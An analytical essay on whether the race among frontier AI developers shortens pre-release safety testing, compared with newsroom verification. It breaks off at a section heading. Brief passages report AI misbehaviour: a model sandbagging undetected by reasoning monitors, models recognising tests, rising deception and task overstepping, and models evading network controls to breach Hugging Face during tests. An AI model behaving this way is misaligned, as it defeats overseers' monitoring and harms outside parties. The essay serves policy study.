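# Competition to Release AI Models First and Its Effect on Safety Testing

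## How AI models and news stories are checked before release

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train and release frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. They test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before the public can use it, but they also compete to release first. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. People have long suspected that newsrooms, too, check less when they race to publish first.

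AI developers and newsrooms both face pressure from preemption, which happens when a rival releases or publishes first. They also face pressure from first-mover advantage, the extra reward for being first. The larger that reward and the closer the rival is to releasing or publishing, the more they stand to lose by spending another day on checks.

### From a trained model to a public release

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and tests several of them. This is part of pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards before the public gets access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good recent account of the process. The two are the same model, configured for everyone as Fable with stricter safeguards and for vetted users as Mythos with looser ones. Anthropic's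 staff ran most of the tests themselves. They based the final risk rating on the version they meant to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots.

Capability tests measure what harm a model could do, or help someone do, in fields such as biology and hacking. Developers set the thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which test results require particular safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had one at the time. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model first goes through tests that are easy to run at scale but measure the danger only indirectly. A low score can help rule out the danger, but a high score does not prove it, so the company also weighs slower evidence, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help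 from the model. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may reveal more later. Ending a round early is therefore more likely to lead testers to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them.

The biology tests on Mythos 5.1 show that slow trials with people can begin before a model's training ends, provided that the early copy resembles the final one. Panels of experts and non-experts tested how far the model would help with a weapon. Separately, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The participants generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a copy without safeguards, which Anthropic considered representative of the final model. A version with safeguards would have refused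 some requests and appeared less capable than it was. The automated tests of skills relevant to entirely new weapons ran on the final version.

Alignment tests check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, and whether it reports honestly on its own work. Some have to be run early because a developer's staff use a model before customers do. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Staff use is also a test, and the evidence it provides takes time to accumulate. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers mainly because they had worked with it extensively and seen it fall short. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker than what it had published for Mythos 5 in August, since staff had used the newer model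 less.

Safeguards need their own tests. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Testers attack both with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and used automated attackers to look for new ones. Results from an old snapshot are little help in judging a new model, because its safeguards can be weaker than its predecessor's. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing the company's own account, that OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 had regressed in this way and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

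External evaluators are organizations outside the developer that test its models. The best known include METR, a research non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, tested the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on each. External evaluators may have methods the developer lacks, and they have less stake in the results. How much they can find out depends on the information and time they get. For Mythos 5.1, METR had the scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably could not reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks entirely by itself.

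*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some external evaluators get no time with a model before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and rerun them, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Longer testing also takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

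The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a near-final version of a model and the model's public release. It is usually much shorter than the whole period of testing. A developer may test snapshots for months and still give an outside evaluator only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that OpenAI defended its testing in 2025 by pointing to automated tools and to tests of "near final" models, but human testers could still have had a very short window. The last round of capability tests, the attacks on the finished safeguards, most outside testing and much of the everyday use by staff have to wait for a near-final model. This work falls in the final weeks before release, when a rival's launch would hurt the developer most.

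OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision to release a model to the company's leaders. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI is supposed to hold back a model while the risk that remains after safeguards is too high. In September 2026, for example, it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests found more deception than in previous models and a greater tendency to overstep the task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it.

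When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card that reports how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers many topics, including training data, internal use, dangerous abilities and safeguards. Most outsiders see this evidence only when they get the model, too late to object before its release. A staged release, which gives selected users the model before the public, reduces this problem slightly. For example, customers with early access to Claude Fable 5 ran their own tests on it, and Anthropic published their feedback when it announced the model.

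Checking continues after a model is launched. OpenAI uses outside tools to monitor all of GPT-6 Astra's work for signs of misaligned behaviour, and the company's governance framework provides for investigating and containing incidents. The equivalent of a news correction is to patch, restrict or withdraw the model.

### From a tip to a published story

Fewer people check a breaking story, and they have far less time. If a contact tells a reporter that the head of a large bank is about to resign, the reporter must first find out how the contact knows, because someone who was in the boardroom is a better source than someone who heard the news secondhand. The reporter then needs a second, independent source, since two people repeating the same rumour count as only one. A document, such as the draft announcement, may be better than either source if it is genuine.

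Verification is the checking a newsroom does before it publishes a claim. For a story about a resignation at a bank, the reporter finds sources, an editor asks who said what and why they might be lying, and sometimes a lawyer is involved. The newsroom also calls the bank for comment. The bank may deny the story with good reasons and save the newsroom from an error, but it may also announce the resignation itself within minutes. The newsroom then loses its scoop, a story that one outlet publishes before its rivals. A reporter who fears losing the scoop has a reason to call late and allow little time for an answer.

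News outlets often publish a story in pieces. They send out a one-line alert, follow it with a few paragraphs, and publish the full story later in the day, while the reporter is still making calls. If the alert turns out to be wrong, the outlet issues a correction that fixes the text and tells readers what was false. In effect, some of the checking has moved to after publication, as it has with AI models that developers monitor in use.

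An embargo removes part of the pressure to publish first. The source gives several outlets the information early, and in return they agree not to publish it before a set time. For example, a scientific journal may send reporters a paper a few days before publishing it. As long as every outlet keeps the agreement, none can publish before the others by skipping a phone call to check the facts.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

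The incentives look alike in outline, and the differences lie mostly in what happens after a mistake.

| | Breaking story | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from speed | The outlet and the reporter, in audience and prestige | The developer, in customers, investment and attention |
| Who bears the cost of an error | The people in the story, readers who act on it, and the outlet's reputation | Users, third parties whom the model harms, and the developer's reputation |
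| How soon an error shows | Usually within hours | Within hours for a crude fault, possibly months or never for a hidden one |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Partly: the outlet can fix the text, but some readers never see the correction | Partly: the developer can patch or withdraw a model on its own servers, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded |

An outlet that falsely reports a banker's resignation usually learns of the error by the evening, because the banker turns up for work and denies the story, and rivals fail to confirm it. False stories about private conduct or secret programmes can go uncorrected for much longer. A flaw in a model may appear only when someone makes an unusual request, or during a long task with little supervision. A capable model may also behave differently under test. OpenAI reported that when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose,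 the monitors that read its written reasoning did not detect it. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI found the model better behaved overall than its predecessor. But Mowshowitz points out that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gave more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models recognise tests and behave differently in them, a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, and running the same tests for more days would not fix that.

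A false news report can ruin a reputation or move a market, and newsrooms have built their habits by learning from such errors. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get to learn this way, because some of the possible harms, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, could be global or irreversible. This makes the comparison with newsrooms less comforting, though the argument is about what might happen and does not show that any released model has come close to causing such harm.

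Unlike a draft news story, which harms almost nobody, an AI model can also do damage before release, both inside the company and beyond it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, several of the company's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call had decided the evaluation need not stop. OpenAI (2026) said the unreleased model in the incident was a research prototype never meant for the public, so it had no launch date to meet. A longer testing window would not have prevented the harm, which happened during the tests. Haste could also matter at stages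 other than public release.

The reward for being first probably differs too. A scoop loses most of its value once a rival has the same story, whereas a model released a month late can still win customers if it is better or cheaper. Being beaten by a rival would therefore be less of a threat to a developer than to a reporter, though far more money is at stake. A reporter is also usually checking something with a definite answer, such as whether the banker is resigning, while a developer has to judge how much risk is acceptable. A deadline can more easily influence that judgment, even if no one skips a test.

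People disagree about how the race to release first affects checking. Some think it cuts checking short, because a rival may release first while testing continues. Others think rivalry encourages careful checking, because customers and readers leave companies and news outlets that let them down. A third view is that releasing early and correcting quickly is better, because wide use reveals faults that no earlier test would have found.

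## The case that racing cuts checking short

Competition can shorten testing even when developers are careful. Suppose two developers each have a nearly finished model and would like another month to improve and test it. Whichever waits may come second, so each plans to release slightly before the other, and the planned date gets earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. At least one developer then releases sooner than it would have without a rival. Much of the testing happens in the last weeks before release, so an earlier release is likely to cut it short.

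### A worked example of preemption

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary preprint, puts this argument into equations, adapting a 1985 model of technology adoption by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. Two firms start work at the same moment, and each chooses a release date t. The quality of a model rises quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling of 1:

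q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

Here γ is the speed of improvement. Profit is proportional to quality, but firms discount the future at a rate r, so profit from a release at time t is multiplied by e^(−rt). The first firm to release takes a share α of the market, more than half, and the other firm gets the rest.

Take γ = 1 and r = 0.1, with time in months (Qi names no unit). A firm without a rival has the whole market and chooses the date that makes e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) as large as possible. It should release once the percentage growth in quality has slowed to the discount rate, which happens at

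t = (1/γ) × ln((γ + r)/r) = ln 11 ≈ 2.4 months

Quality is then 10/11, or 0.91, and the discounted profit is 0.715.

Now add the rival. A firm that comes second has nobody left to beat, so it waits the full 2.4 months and earns (1 − α) × 0.715. The leader releases on the date when going first pays exactly as much as that:

α × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = (1 − α) × 0.715

Until this date, each firm would rather let the other release first, but afterward each would rather be first itself. Any plan to release later therefore fails, because one firm would release before the other. If the first firm gets 55% of the market, the equation gives a release at about 1.05 months. If it gets 80%, the release comes at 0.20 months, or six days.

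| Market share of the first to release | Leader's release date (months) | Quality at release | Harm, on Qi's scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The 51% row is perhaps the most surprising. An advantage of one percentage point over an even split brings the release forward by about three weeks. A lone firm's profit hardly changes near its best release date, so a firm that releases a few days early loses almost no profit and gains the larger share.

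The discount rate of 10% a month is steep, since profit a year away loses about 70% of its value. But impatience does not explain the result, because even at 1% a month, a leader with a 55% share would release after about a month and a half, while a lone firm would wait 4.6 months.

Qi also calculates when a planner who counted the harm to society would release a model. With harm weighted as in Qi's baseline, the planner would release at 2.64 months. The lone firm, which ignores that harm, would release only about a week earlier. With a rival and a 70% share for the leader, release comes at 0.38 months, more than two months before the planner's date. In this example, rivalry accounts for nearly all of the early release, rather than the firm's disregard for harm to the public.

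The preprint is inconsistent about when the follower releases its model. Qi states that both firms release together on the early date, but the equation above makes sense only if the follower waits until 2.4 months. If both released on the early date, each would get half the market for a poor model, and either would have done better by waiting. The dates in the table are therefore the leader's.

### What the example takes for granted

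Qi's most important assumption is that more time always means less harm. Harm is (1 − q)², where q is quality, so it can only fall as quality rises, and quality can only rise with time. "Quality" here covers everything from a model's general ability to its safeguards, but a frontier model's ability can improve without its safeguards improving. A month of further training may make the model better at helping with a cyberattack, and a month of testing reduces harm only if the developer acts on what it finds. Qi's example shows why a firm would stop work early, but concluding that it would stop testing early requires the further assumption that testing is the work it cuts. That is plausible because much testing happens late, though a firm could also drop a feature or a training run.

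The highest market shares are hard to accept. With α = 0.8, a firm that releases a model of quality 0.18 keeps four-fifths of the market even after its rival releases one of quality 0.91. Customers of AI developers can switch more easily than that, though companies that have built products on one model may be slow to do so. Qi also assumes that a model's quality is fixed at release, whereas developers keep patching and improving theirs. The firms also have no reputation to lose, which matters because in other economists' models, firms that care about their reputation check more when they have rivals.

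Qi extends the argument to more than two firms and concludes that each additional rival brings the release forward. If the leader has a 55% share, a third firm would move the release date from 1.05 months to 0.36. Much of this effect comes from Qi's assumption that the leader keeps its 55% however many firms there are and the followers split the rest, so coming second gets worse with every entrant. The effect would be smaller if entrants also took customers from the leader. Qi's policy conclusions, including that compulsory delays backfire, rest on further assumptions about what firms may do while they wait.

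### Errors in breaking news, with and without a rival

Reporters decide more directly whether to check, because they can publish a story now or hold it until someone confirms it. Shahanaghi (2022), in *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*, models outlets that have all heard the same rumour. If the rumour is true, each outlet will eventually find a source who confirms it, though nobody knows when. If it is false, no source ever will, so the longer an outlet goes without confirmation, the less likely the rumour looks. An outlet can publish at any time, even without confirmation, and readers cannot tell whether it had any.

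In this model, an outlet's reward for publishing a story is k times its credibility, which is the probability readers assign to its having confirmed the story. Outlets that report later than their rivals have a smaller k. If the story is false, the outlet receives a penalty β for the damage to its reputation. Checking requires only time, so outlets could avoid every error by taking longer to check.

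Consider the case of a single outlet that faces a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5. If readers trusted it completely, it would be tempted to publish every rumour, because it would gain 1 from an unconfirmed story and lose at most 0.5. Readers understand this and trust it less, until its credibility falls to β/k, or one half, where the reward for a false story equals the penalty. Half of the outlet's reports are then unconfirmed, even though it has no competitor.

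The outlet itself is worse off for this. If it could commit to publishing only confirmed stories, readers would trust it fully and it would earn 1 from every true story instead of 0.5. It cannot make that commitment, because once readers have decided how much to trust it, it always gains by skipping the check on the next story. Shahanaghi calls this a lack of commitment power.

Rivalry adds to the problem. Suppose the penalty is raised to 1.5, so that a lone outlet always checks, and the outlet thinks a story is 70% likely to be true. If readers trust the outlet fully, publishing at once is worth 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55. Waiting for confirmation is worth 0.7, so a lone outlet waits. If it has a competitor that is equally quick at finding sources, and whoever publishes second gets nothing, an outlet that waits will be first only half the time. Waiting is then worth 0.35, so publishing unchecked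 is the better choice. With this penalty and one competitor, that is true whenever the outlets think the story is more likely true than false. If they give it only a 30% chance of being true, waiting is still better.

In Shahanaghi's model, readers respond to this by trusting early reports less. When outlets fear being beaten, their credibility starts low and rises with time, which gives them a reason to wait. This reduces the pressure to publish early but doesn't remove it, and a second effect adds to it. When one outlet reports a story, the others become more confident that it is true, and several may then publish without checking it themselves. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that takes a rival's uneventful launch as a sign that its own model is safe, although the two models may have different flaws.

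Competition also does not always increase errors in this model. If the penalty is so small that even the last outlet to report could earn more than it risks, the outlets are already careless, and they lose nothing extra by being beaten to the story. An additional outlet can improve accuracy later in a story, since its silence suggests that it could not confirm the rumour either.

An AI developer with no serious rival would still be tempted to cut testing short. Customers see a model's launch but not the tests the developer skipped, and many of the rewards arrive before anyone has found the faults. The longer a fault takes to surface, the lower the penalty the developer can expect. Short tests therefore don't prove that developers are racing, and ending the race would not necessarily lengthen them. Outside evaluators who could confirm how much testing took place might help with or without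 a race, because customers would then have a reason to reward thorough testing.

A safety framework can be seen as a developer's attempt to bind itself, but the developer can also rewrite it. Qi gives the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a promise to delay models when its safety measures lagged behind their capabilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that holding back would not help if rivals carried on. In this case, it is hard to separate the effect of the weak commitment from the effect of the race.

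### From "racing to the precipice" to recent models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the AI version of the argument with a model in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

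If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, then n teams will each settle on

s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both one half. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. The same happens when skill counts for much more than the speed a team can gain by cutting corners. So even in this model racing need not be dangerous, and the risk depends largely on how much time precautions take and how bad it is to lose.

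Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing about teams' skill can increase the risk of disaster. In their example with two teams, the risk rises from one half to two-thirds if the teams know their own skill or each other's. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut precautions. Unexpectedly, adding teams makes disaster less likely if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough. In that case, only unskilled teams take big risks, and they rarely win against a large field.

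Unlike the release of another chatbot, that race ends once, with a single winner and possibly a catastrophe. In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues replaced the single choice with a series of safe or unsafe steps and asked when unsafe development would spread and when it would harm society. Their approach led to the experiment described below.

More recently, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied the effect of the number of firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because the other firms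 are racing too and a catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends that argument. If a disaster would be equally bad for the company that caused it and for its rivals, the harm counts equally against releasing and against waiting, so it doesn't affect the company's choice. A bigger possible disaster then does not slow the race. This depends on waiting giving no protection, for example because a rival will release something just as dangerous anyway. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which companies decide before the race starts whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the possible damage exceeds the advantage of being first.

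Theorists also disagree about risk and secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold. In this model, high risk rules out perpetual racing, and hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back, whereas Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition tends to increase spending on safety, but the competition is among businesses that use a model, not among its developers. These results follow from each author's assumptions about payoffs and information, so the models can explain how a race might cut checking short but cannot establish that it does.

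### An experiment on safe and unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

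The two players also earned small amounts in each round. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Choosing Unsafe created a risk, for the winner only, of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. This risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

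Over a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would each expect about 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Racing therefore would not reduce the players' expected units in the 10% group, but it would eliminate most of them in the 90% group.

The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs, excluding the first round. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and its difference from the other two is only just statistically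 significant.

They then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent. In the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high after the opponent had just done so. But two players who were both reckless from the start would produce some of the same pattern. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance allows for such differences between pairs, and in it the effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

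The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Among players who had both chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, perhaps because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

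A more basic limitation is that every player had a rival. Without a group playing alone, there is no way to separate the Unsafe choices caused by competition from those caused by the higher payments in each round. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worry about AI is mostly about harm to others. Still, people chose Unsafe more than half the time even when doing so could lose them nearly everything they had won, which fits the idea that a race can lead people into choices that leave both sides worse off. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game used more extreme strategies than people did.

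### Observations that would count against this view

The most direct test would compare a developer's testing windows when a rival was about to launch with its windows when none was close. If they were equally long, racing could hardly be what shortens them. Qi predicts that developers work longer on each model when they have fewer competitors, and that a firm with a large lead waits longer than one with a small lead. If firms with large leads tested just as briefly as those with small leads, that would fit Shahanaghi's case of a lone outlet better than a race.

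Release dates alone are limited evidence that racing shortens testing. Qi treats several launches within a few days as a sign of preemption, but the equation, read consistently, implies that the follower releases well after the leader. Companies may also launch together because they all got new chips around the same time. And a developer might respond to a rival by releasing a smaller model that has completed every test, in which case the race would change which model it released but not how thoroughly it tested that model.

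Evidence that developers lose very little by coming second would also count against this view, though the 51% row in the table suggests that being first would stop mattering only if its advantage were very small. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results even though rivals were close behind. A series of such cases, especially ones in which the developer lost customers, would be strong evidence that test results can override the pressure to release first.

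Checking could get shorter without getting worse. Automated tests may do in a day what used to take testers a month, and the last weeks of a long test may find little. If serious faults were no more common after release in models with short testing windows than in comparable models with long ones, the race would be saving time without reducing safety. The economists Hill and Stein have made a similar comparison among scientists racing to publish. The comparison is harder with AI models, because a model with undiscovered faults looks the same as one without faults.

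## The case that rivalry rewards careful checking

Competition can also make companies more careful, because customers can compare rivals. *The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) shows that this comparison can lead news outlets to check stories more than they would without a rival. Someone who reads only one newspaper cannot tell whether a correct story came from careful checking or a lucky guess, but someone who reads two can at least see which one rushed.

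### How a second newsroom reveals who checked

In the model, two outlets each receive a tip on the same question, such as whether an official took bribes. A tip is right with probability π. Each outlet either publishes at once or investigates, without knowing what the other will do. An outlet that investigates always learns the truth but cannot publish until the second period. Half of all outlets cannot investigate and always publish at once. For the rest, the cost of investigating, c, varies randomly from story to story. It is sometimes slightly negative, because editors would check some stories for their own satisfaction.

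The first outlet to publish earns a scoop value, v, and the two share it if they publish at the same time. Each outlet also earns a reputation, which is the probability readers assign to its being capable once the truth is known. This probability starts at one half. Readers see which outlet published first, but not how much work either did.

A lone outlet investigates if

c ≤ (1 − π) × (reputation if right − reputation if wrong)

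Suppose tips are right 60% of the time and the cost of investigating ranges evenly from −0.1 to 2. Incapable outlets are often right too, so a correct story is only weak evidence that an outlet is capable. The lone outlet's reputation is 0.51 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, so investigating is worth less than 0.01 to it. It checks about 5% of its stories, and it would have checked nearly all of those for its own satisfaction anyway.

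When an outlet has a rival, publishing second shows that it investigated, because no outlet in the model waits for any other reason. Its reputation then rises to 1, whereas it would have been between 0.42 and 0.46 if the outlet had published at once. The rival publishes at once 86% of the time, so an outlet that investigates usually publishes second and gets the credit. On average, investigating now adds 0.49 to its reputation. If scoops are worth nothing, a capable outlet investigates 28% of its stories.

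If publishing first is worth v, the gain from investigating falls by v/2. At v = 0.5, an outlet with a rival checks 17% of its stories. It checks less than a lone outlet only if v is above about 0.98, which is nearly the whole difference in value between a perfect reputation and none. Pant and Trombetta therefore expect competition to improve slow investigations, such as the 2017 reports of sexual abuse in Hollywood, and to harm coverage of urgent events such as terrorist attacks. Shahanaghi found that competition increases errors, partly because readers in that model do not compare publication times when they judge outlets.

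The result depends heavily on what readers can see. The table applies the model's formulas to the same example.

| What readers know | Stories checked by a lone outlet | With a rival, scoop worth nothing | With a rival, scoop worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each story was right | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Also which outlet published first | 5% | 28% | 17% |
| Also how long each outlet took | 33% | 33% | 19% |

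Rivalry increases checking only in the middle row of the table. If readers know nothing about timing, a careful outlet gets no extra credit for publishing second and still risks losing the scoop. If readers know how long each outlet took, an outlet can show it was careful without having a rival, and competition can only make it hurry. Pant and Trombetta consider both of these cases unrealistic for news.

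Even where competition increases checking, readers can end up worse off as technology makes the first tip more reliable. Incapable outlets are then right more often, so capable ones gain less by investigating and do less of it. Readers in a hurry benefit from the better tips, but patient readers, who in this version of the model wait for a later report to settle the matter, get fewer such reports. If enough readers are patient, the audience as a whole loses. In the example above, though, the effect on checking is tiny. When scoops are worth nothing, raising the reliability of tips from 60% to 90% reduces the share of stories checked from 28.2% to 28.1%.

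The assumption that matters most for AI is that an outlet comes second only if it is careful. Developers start training at different times and with different amounts of computing power, so a company may release late only because it was behind. If customers cannot tell a slow developer from a careful one, their situation is closer to the top row of the table, where a rival makes matters worse.

### The "race to the top"

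Anthropic's version of the argument relies less on release dates and more on rivals copying good practice. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says it hoped its safety framework would make safeguards a requirement for launching its own models and encourage other developers to adopt similar policies, which it calls a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the other companies followed within months.

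Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months to publish one, and argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer is safe enough. Some companies may have been responding to governments rather than to Anthropic. Publishing a framework is also much easier than delaying a launch, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence that anyone tested for longer.

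Companies can also copy a weaker policy. Williams and Freund worry that rivals will imitate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic defended the decision by arguing that pausing alone would not help. Holden Karnofsky adds, in a personal essay also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always allowed for dropping key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. So Anthropic, the company best known for the race to the top, does not count on that race to protect a developer that waits alone.

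### What customers have rewarded so far

Anthropic also argues that safety attracts customers. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told WIRED that "no one says 'we want a less safe product,'" according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large corporate customers. Amodei is surely right that nobody asks for less safety, but buyers seldom choose between models that differ only in safety. They also care about price and ability, and may care about them more.

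Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to figures from the company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This could mean that businesses reward safety, or simply that they preferred Anthropic's models. Later sales fit the second explanation better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company's revenue growth slowed to a still very fast 45% in the third quarter, and links the slowdown to disappointing Claude models and an impressive rival from OpenAI. Price also matters. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing.

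Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 AI decision-makers in which the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). These measure what AI achieves after purchase, so buyers could still be ruling out models they consider unsafe. None of this evidence separates the effect of safety from that of price or ability. A better test would be whether customers leave a developer after a safety failure when the ability and price of its models have not changed.

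Customers react to faults they experience themselves. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a chief executive promising on a Sunday to fix an untrustworthy model, with some fixes due that day. This is good evidence that customers can force quick repairs. However, a developer that can repair a fault within a day has less reason to delay a launch to look for it.

Advertising safety may also backfire. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how airlines learned to keep any hint of danger out of their advertisements, because talk of safety made passengers think about crashes. Gioino thinks Amodei's warnings have reassured corporate buyers and investors but may have made the wider public more suspicious of all AI, including Anthropic's. The article has no sales figures to test this. If Gioino is right, a developer has a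 reason to test thoroughly for its business customers but little reason to tell the public about the testing.

The US government has punished a developer for restricting how its models are used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still fighting over the label in court. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also told investors its views on safety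 could bring "political backlash". The dispute shows that a cautious company can lose a large buyer, although it concerns how customers may use a model, not how long Anthropic tests it.

### Whether outsiders can see how much testing was done

Outsiders can learn more about how a frontier model was tested than newspaper readers can about how a story was checked. Developers publish system cards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them. But the policy allows redactions, and developers largely decide what their own documents contain. A customer would struggle to tell from these documents which of two companies had tested more.

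Even specialists disagree about who deserves a reputation for safety. In November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a statement attacking the company's safety branding. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), objects mainly to Anthropic's attempt to build AI that improves itself. Such a dispute can change a company's reputation without revealing how long it tested its latest model.

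Rivalry would lengthen testing only if customers had comparable information that someone outside the developer had confirmed, such as how long evaluators had the near-final model and which tests they left unfinished. But the bottom row of the table suggests that most of the benefit of this information would come even without a rival.

### When failures become public, and who pays for them

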